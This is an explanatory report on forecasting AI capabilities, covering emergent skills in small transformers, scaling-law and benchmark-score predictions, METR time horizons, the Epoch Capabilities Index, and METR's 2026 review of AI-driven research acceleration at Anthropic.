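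The team compared the copies of the model saved just before and just after each jump. They recorded the attention patterns of the later copy's heads and imposed them on the earlier copy's heads, leaving the earlier copy's parameters unchanged. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy could therefore already use the information, but its attention heads could not yet locate it.

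On one test, the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Before the jump, one attention head attended mainly to the wrong name, "John", and afterwards it attended to "Mary". Two other tests gave similar results, and in each the improvement depended on several heads working together. That may be why progress is so abrupt, since a head that finds the previous token helps little with copying until another head uses its output.

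Artificial tasks with a known correct pattern showed what makes attention hard to learn. In one task, each output depended on a fixed subset of the inputs. With 8 inputs, a small transformer learned every version. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one input or on all of them. In a harder version with 16 inputs, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps but learned the task in under 1,000 when its attention was steered towards the correct inputs. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each one searches separately for a useful pattern.

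These results support the view that networks learn skills in steps, but they fit less well with the fixed order that Michaud and colleagues assumed. How often a skill is useful may determine roughly when a network learns it, while the random seed shifts the exact moment. The skills were elementary, and the team tested each mainly with a single prompt. Answers to different prompts for the same skill became correct at different training steps, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

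### Forecasting a jump during training

If the parts of a mechanism form one after another, an early part could serve as a warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this with induction, using the first head of the pair, which attends to the previous token, as the warning sign. Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which some sequences repeat, using 30 seeds with otherwise identical settings. The networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

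Howe's rule triggered when the previous-token score reached 0.10, and predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' warning. To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because their language had no repetition or because they had only one layer. For the blind tests, he recorded the rules and pass marks in his own public repository before running the experiments.

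| Test | Forecasts that were right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Blind test: wider network, rarer repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind test: different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The simple alarm failed in a language that Howe designed to defeat it. In the earlier languages, looking at the previous token helped a network only with copying, but in this one the network also needed it to predict ordinary text. The previous-token head therefore formed whether or not the network could learn to copy, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where copying was impossible. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying in the network's output, raised no false alarms in those 10 runs and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the runs where the network learned to copy.

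The fixed delay also failed. When Howe halved the learning rate or the number of examples per step, the gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. But across 80 runs, the alarm usually came after about 84% of the steps needed to reach the ability. He therefore replaced the fixed delay with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 5,000 predicts that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs of another blind test at a new learning rate. But with only five runs, a rule that is right 60% of the time would still pass 8% of the time.

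Howe also reports predictions that failed. He had expected the previous-token head to form even in the first language without repetition, but it didn't. In one set of grokking experiments, no rule could predict the jump with a false alarm rate of 5% or less, because networks that could never succeed showed stronger signs of progress than those about to succeed.

### What large models would require

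All these forecasts concern one basic skill in very small networks, which Howe trained on a single consumer graphics card. Published models provide some support, since the previous-token head appeared before copying in seven series from three model families. But each series has only one run per configuration, so we can't tell from them whether the method would predict differences between seeds.

A developer using this approach on a large model would have to know which internal change comes before the ability. Researchers know this for copying but not for most abilities that people worry about. An ability such as finding flaws in software probably depends on many skills, and seeing one of them early may not help much in predicting when the rest will appear. The developer would also need comparison runs in which the ability cannot form, to measure the false-alarm rate. Howe suggests removing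 the relevant training examples or restricting the architecture, which is possible at any size but expensive for large models.

The relation between alarm and ability would also have to hold when the developer changes the training method, and a laboratory could hardly check this on its largest model if it trains that model only once. Training small models with many seeds might reveal how the chance of success changes with size, but nobody has yet shown that those odds can be extrapolated to the largest models. Even a reliable alarm would come too late to help the developer decide whether to start the run. If the 84% figure held for a large model, the developer would already have used most of the compute needed to reach the ability.

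## Predicting a larger model's test scores before it is trained

A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run needs a forecast based on smaller models. Forecasters can use scaling laws to predict the larger model's loss, and they usually add a second curve to convert the predicted loss into a test score.

### From compute to loss to score

The two-step method works like this:

1. Train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to their losses, and calculate the loss for the planned compute budget.
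2. Take models whose loss and test score are both known, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates the two.
3. Put the predicted loss into the second curve to get a predicted score.

The second curve is usually a logistic function, the form that Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, use as their standard of comparison. It can be written as

score = floor + range / (1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

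The floor is the score from guessing, and the range is the difference between the floor and the highest score models can reach. L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway up that range, and k sets how steep the curve is. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss tend to get similar scores, which makes loss a convenient middle step. The forecaster can therefore fit one curve to models of many sizes, and to copies saved partway through training.

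Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the test has four options per question, and the two fitted curves are

loss = 1.8 + 0.8 × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.15)

score = 25% + 70% / (1 + e^(20 × (loss − 2.1)))

The last two columns of the table show how the forecast changes if the predicted loss is off by 0.02, or about 1%.

| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Predicted score | Score if the loss is 0.02 higher | Score if the loss is 0.02 lower |
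|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.600 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10²¹ | 2.366 | 25.3% | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| 10²² | 2.201 | 33.2% | 30.7% | 36.6% |
| 10²³ | 2.084 | 65.6% | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.001 | 86.5% | 83.1% | 89.1% |

At 10²¹ FLOP the error hardly affects the score, because the curve is flat there. At 10²³ FLOP the same error puts the two outcomes 13 points apart. The curve is steepest at L₀, where each 0.01 change in loss changes the score by 3.5 points. Even an excellent forecast of the loss can therefore give a mediocre forecast of the score.

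The second curve can also be wrong, because its ceiling is hard to estimate from early points, as it is for the reinforcement learning curves. A curve that levels off at 60% instead of 95% can match the first three scores in the table, but it predicts 52% at 10²³ FLOP and 58% at 10²⁴. If all the small models score at chance, the developer can't fit the second curve.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

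OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts made before a large model was finished. GPT-4's training run was too big to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods meant to behave the same way at every size, and used predictions from small runs to check that they did.

One prediction concerned the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training text. The team fitted the formula

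L(C) = a × C^b + c

where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any of its results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it.

The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a benchmark on which models write short Python functions. OpenAI did not use a separate curve for the loss here. The team related compute directly to the pass rate on each problem:

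−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes low pass rates count heavily. If a model solves each of two problems in half its attempts, the left side is 0.69. If it solves one in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%, the average pass rate is still 50%, but the left side is 1.20. Progress on a problem that the model rarely solves therefore shows up clearly, even when it would barely change the ordinary score.

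A pass rate near zero is hard to measure, so the formula covers only problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded their predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one shown in detail, was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

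An extrapolation by a factor of 1,000 is impressive, especially with the predictions recorded in advance, but it covered only selected problems and used a measure chosen to be smooth. OpenAI reported no forecast for GPT-4's score on the whole benchmark (67.0%). It also kept the model's size and training compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that was still hard to predict. This task, from a competition to find tests on which larger models do worse, asks whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone accepts a 10% chance of winning $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, and happens to win. The right answer is no, since the bet loses $85 on average. But in all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can pick up the wrong rule and judge each bet by its outcome. *Agentic Large Language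 Models* explains that larger models may choose such a tempting wrong answer more consistently because they are more confident. GPT-4's score rose sharply, even though scores had fallen as earlier models grew and extending that trend would have predicted a further drop.

### How often the loss predicts the score

OpenAI described its forecasts in detail for only one benchmark. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks, using results that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024. It tested whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Scores on 18 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or shot up suddenly.

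The trend could also depend on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of mostly web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

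Results also depended on how researchers ran the experiments. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of them showed a different pattern there. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second, perhaps partly because the first project offered fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first project, because the models in the second covered too narrow a range of losses.

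The BoolQ result suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models. The 39% also includes only tasks whose trend is a straight line. An S-shaped curve would fit the tasks with a sudden rise, although a forecaster who had seen only the flat part could not have predicted where the rise would come. The 39% is therefore not a success rate for forecasts in general, but it does show that a forecaster can't assume a new task will follow a regular trend, and that a trend found in one laboratory needs checking in another.

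### The trouble with wrong options

Multiple-choice tests ought to be easy to forecast, since the model only has to pick a letter or a short answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found out why they aren't. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the calculation that produces its mark:

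1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, measured against everything it could have written.
2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the options gives the correct option's share.
4. The mark is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

The study measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute at each stage. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the third step, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the final mark tracked compute even less closely.

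The third step is what makes the score hard to predict, because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 40%, the model gets the question right when the other three have 20% each, but wrong when one of them has the remaining 60%. The correct option's probability is the same in both cases, so forecasting it isn't enough to predict whether the model will get the question right.

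Larger models often assign more probability to both the right and wrong options. Suppose a small model assigns 2% to the correct option and 1% to the most probable wrong option, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. A larger model assigns 10% to the correct option and 15% to the wrong one. The correct option is five times as probable as before, but the score on the question falls from 1 to 0 because the wrong option is now more probable.

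These fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test. Suppose a model gives the correct option a 30% probability on each of two questions, and gives the strongest wrong option 25% on average. If the wrong option gets 25% both times, the model answers both questions correctly. If it gets 5% on one and 45% on the other, the model answers only one correctly. The average probabilities are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict the score.

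The Brier score smoothed out some apparent jumps in the 2023 work on emergent abilities, but it did not solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They did not try this, and they warn that these probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude among models that give the correct option the same probability.

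### Fine-tuning small models to reveal a coming ability

Wrong options are not the only difficulty, since on many tests the small models score no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got a signal from such models by training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and more training examples move this threshold further. The team described the pattern with the formulas

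score = B + A × max(T(D) − loss, 0)

T(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

where D is the number of training examples and T(D) is the threshold. The score stays at B until the loss drops below the threshold, then rises in a straight line. After fitting the constants to many fine-tuned models, the team set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will pick up the task without fine-tuning.

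They tried this with copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved during its training, and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one on all four benchmarks. They also withheld the later copies to measure how far ahead the method worked. Forecasts succeeded using only copies trained with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first model to beat chance on MMLU, and up to 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The factors were 1.9 for the common sense benchmark and 2.3 for the grammar benchmark.

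Epoch AI estimates that leading models' training compute grows fivefold each year, so a factor of 4.3 gives about eleven months' notice. The test was fairly lenient, because it accepted any error up to 0.1. In the invented example above, two models whose compute differs by a factor of ten differ in loss by 0.083. Snell and colleagues also point out that their method falls far short of OpenAI's factor of 1,000. But OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems some of the time.

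The team made one forecast that nobody has been able to check. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to make progress on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta's largest Llama 2 model has only 70 billion parameters, and it solved 0.16% of the problems. The team also doesn't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

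### Using other developers' models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models, but they can download hundreds of existing ones. Comparing these models by training compute works poorly, because some developers use compute much more efficiently than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

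They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for a few weighted sums of the scores that captured most of the differences between models. The first sum, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second emphasised reasoning and the third mainly programming. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on a harder task from these three sums. For most tests, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and checked it on the other 30, which used more.

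The curves predicted the larger models' scores well on four tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth rises. Curves based on training compute did much worse. The team also fitted a curve using only models weaker than GPT-4 and used it to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of tasks that require acting over many steps. The predictions were close, and they depended heavily on programming scores.

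Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models, most of them newly released, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because the team could not have adjusted the formulas to suit the new models.

However, the method predicts one test score from a model's standard scores, and in these trials the standard scores came from the large model itself, which had already been trained. To make a forecast before training, a developer would first have to predict those scores. This may be possible, since the main weighted sum rises steadily with the logarithm of compute within each family, but it would bring back the first step of the two-step method and its errors. The method also assumes that benchmark questions have not leaked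 into the training text.

### A neural network as the forecaster

If no single formula fits every task, a program could learn the possible patterns from past training runs. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 19.5 million parameters, on 144 published runs of language models with between 90 million and 1 billion parameters. The network takes a language model's scores so far and the probabilities that model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the model's later scores. Averaging the loss over tokens discards information that the individual probabilities contain.

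Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The team gave the curves an advantage by supplying the true later losses, which a real forecaster would have to predict, so the 3.56 points include only the error from the second step. The curves' error was about four times as large on models from unfamiliar families as on new runs of familiar ones.

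The network's error varied widely between tasks. On HellaSwag it was 0.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the curve. On BoolQ it was 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 from always guessing the average score. The network's uncertainty estimates were fairly reliable, since ranges meant to include 80% of the results included 77.6%.

About 90% of the network's advantage came from using the run's earlier scores. In these tests, it made its predictions after the first 20% of a run. It can help a developer decide whether to stop a run early, but it can't predict scores before the run begins. It picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves. The tests covered only tasks in which a model chooses among given answers.

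### Giving small models part of the solution

The most recent method makes the test easier without changing the small models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a model part of a worked solution and varies how much. The forecaster can do this by showing only the beginning of the solution, blanking out some of its words, or letting a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token.

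For both small and large models, accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in which showing another 40% of the solution helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute (FLOP) | No help | 40% of the solution | 80% of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
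| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 10²² | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 10²³ | 26.9% | | |

A developer who has trained only the two smallest models sees scores below 1% without help, which are little use for predicting how larger models will score. But the scores of models given part of the solution show that moving one column to the right has the same effect as moving one row down. The 10²¹ model scores 26.9% when given 80% of the solution, so the developer can forecast that a model with a hundred times the compute will score 26.9% without help.

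Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the idea on Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, no model below 10²² FLOP solved more than about 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the largest solved 25.9%. Using hints from the stronger model, and fitting only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced that error by only one point. Across all the model families and tests, including competition mathematics and very hard expert questions, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

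Random variation between training runs still affected the forecasts. The team had trained up to three models with different seeds at each compute budget and averaged their scores. With only one model per budget, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Hints that blanked out words gave forecasts for Delphi that were too low, while hints that showed the beginning of the solution gave forecasts that were too high, so the two worked well only when averaged.

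These results are the most promising so far for tests on which small models fail, because they extrapolate across a factor of 1,000 in compute from scores near zero. But the large models already existed, and the team chose its formula after seeing accuracy across whole families, including the largest models. Delphi was the only one of the five families built for this kind of study. A forecast recorded before the next larger model is trained would be a better test.

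### The test has to come first

All these methods begin with a known task, so none of them can find a skill that nobody has listed. Fine-tuning requires training examples for the task, and hints require worked solutions. Ruan's curves need weaker models' scores on it. Hu's network can predict scores on tasks that were missing from its training, but it still needs the current model's early scores on them.

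Getting worked solutions may be the hardest part of forecasting the abilities that worry safety researchers most. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose extending their method to long tasks by replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. They estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so forecasts from small models could save a lot of money. But someone would still have to build the simulation and complete the attack first to produce an attempt to replay.

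## Forecasting from trends over time, and how past forecasts did

Forecasts from small models estimate what a larger model would score, but not when a model will reach that score. To estimate the date, forecasters plot the best results so far against time and extend the trend.

A trend line over time combines everything that changed during the period. Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, roughly the rates that Epoch AI and Ho's team estimated. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If a chip shortage held compute growth to 2.5-fold, effective compute would grow only 7.5-fold, and on a logarithmic scale progress would slow to 74% of its former pace. Progress could therefore fall below the trend line even if every scaling law stayed accurate. A forecast from the line also depends on companies continuing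 to raise their budgets and choosing to train larger models.

In return, the forecaster doesn't need to know which invention comes next, as the projection by Ho and colleagues showed when reasoning models arrived.

### Measuring models by the length of a task

Tracking a long trend requires a measure that works for both old and new models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that most benchmarks don't provide one because models score near the maximum too soon.

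METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses the time people need for a task as a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
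2. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.

One way to write the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two values imply a k of about 0.58. The curve then predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. It would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that number mostly reflects the shape of the formula. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

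The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so an employee familiar with the code might need much less time. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

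| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 values are higher than METR's first estimates because METR re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). The earlier estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the values up to Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high.

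When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% lies beyond the data. Small changes in the fitted curve then change the estimate a lot, and the true horizon could be 20 hours or 60.

### One year ahead from 16 hours

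METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Starting from 16 hours,

horizon after t days = 16 hours × 2^(t / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |
| 196 days | 1.9 | 58 hours | 212 hours |

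In 40-hour weeks, the higher forecast rises from almost seven weeks after one year to more than two working years after two years. The lower forecast rises from a week and a half to about five weeks. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon was already 32 hours, every forecast doubles, so the trend reaches any given horizon one doubling time earlier.

Both rates fit the data they come from, so choosing between them depends on why growth sped up. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. METR's public horizons don't yet show whether this is right, because the models that would settle it are at the limit of what the tasks can measure.

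The forecast also applies only to tasks like those METR used. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons grew at broadly similar rates across fields, but their lengths differed greatly. A model with a 58-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only minutes in another field.

### The bend of 2024

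The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale and can add harder ones as they appear. Its highest score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. In September 2026, it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the faster pace had continued.

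A forecaster who extended the old rate of about 8 points a year from GPT-4 would have predicted 154 for September 2026. That is 13 points too low, or nearly a year of progress at the new rate. Nobody could have predicted the faster rate from the earlier scores.

Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three, around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task, which may explain the difference. But the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

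### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly scores on a new benchmark can rise, and how much they depend on the test conditions. It consists of interactive puzzles in which the model receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve all the puzzles. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

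On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with another harness that let it use OpenAI's features for managing long contexts.

A straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted about 40% for early September, and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% would have predicted about 66%. The S-shaped forecast was very close to the score on the standard harness but 34 points off the score on the other. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models, so a question about ARC-AGI-3 has a clear answer if it names that harness. The higher score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what the model can do with good supporting software.

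FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted a little longer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. In the meantime, Epoch AI had corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the tier had gone from 50 problems to 43, so part of the rise may come from changes to the test. A saturated benchmark also can't be used to forecast the next model's performance.

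### METR's review of Anthropic

A trend over time may also steepen because AI systems help with the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) gave the most detailed outside estimate of this effect so far.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

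The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

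This result depends heavily on unreleased models. In the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

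METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute had supplied half of the earlier pace and its contribution stayed the same, everything else would have had to advance 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this guess very uncertain and thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% is read as a simple share, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

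The direct evidence for that share is weak. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight, because people answered quickly and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code was of equal quality, coding agents at least doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and even a correct figure would not show how much faster the models improve, since research also has to wait for experiments.

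Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

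METR lists reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, and AI performance on messier work may have improved less. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change since. But the pace could rise further if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

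### What Anthropic had said, and what came after

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where the company makes two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. Its public risk report in August said that progress had sped up, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above 2 plausible.

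METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, which is both "less than 2" and "about 2", though the two descriptions give readers different impressions. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not reached the threshold by July.

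Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The company did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. Trend lines generally have this problem, because several new models may have to come out before a steeper slope can be distinguished from chance variation.

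At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date. If the delay is real, no scaling law accounts for it, and six weeks is nearly half of an 89-day doubling time.

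### Forecasts that came due

In Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest, forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that they also underestimated the MMLU score, predicting 57.1% when the actual score was 67.5%. The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, produced many answers to each problem, and chose the most frequent one. Forecasters could not have told from earlier scores how well that combination would work.

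The same forecasters were too optimistic about how well image networks would resist deliberately altered pictures. They predicted 70.4% accuracy, and the best network reached 66.6%. Progress on one kind of test is evidently a poor guide to progress on another, even over a single year.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other topics) longer-range questions. Its 2025 paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, graded the near-term answers.

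| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
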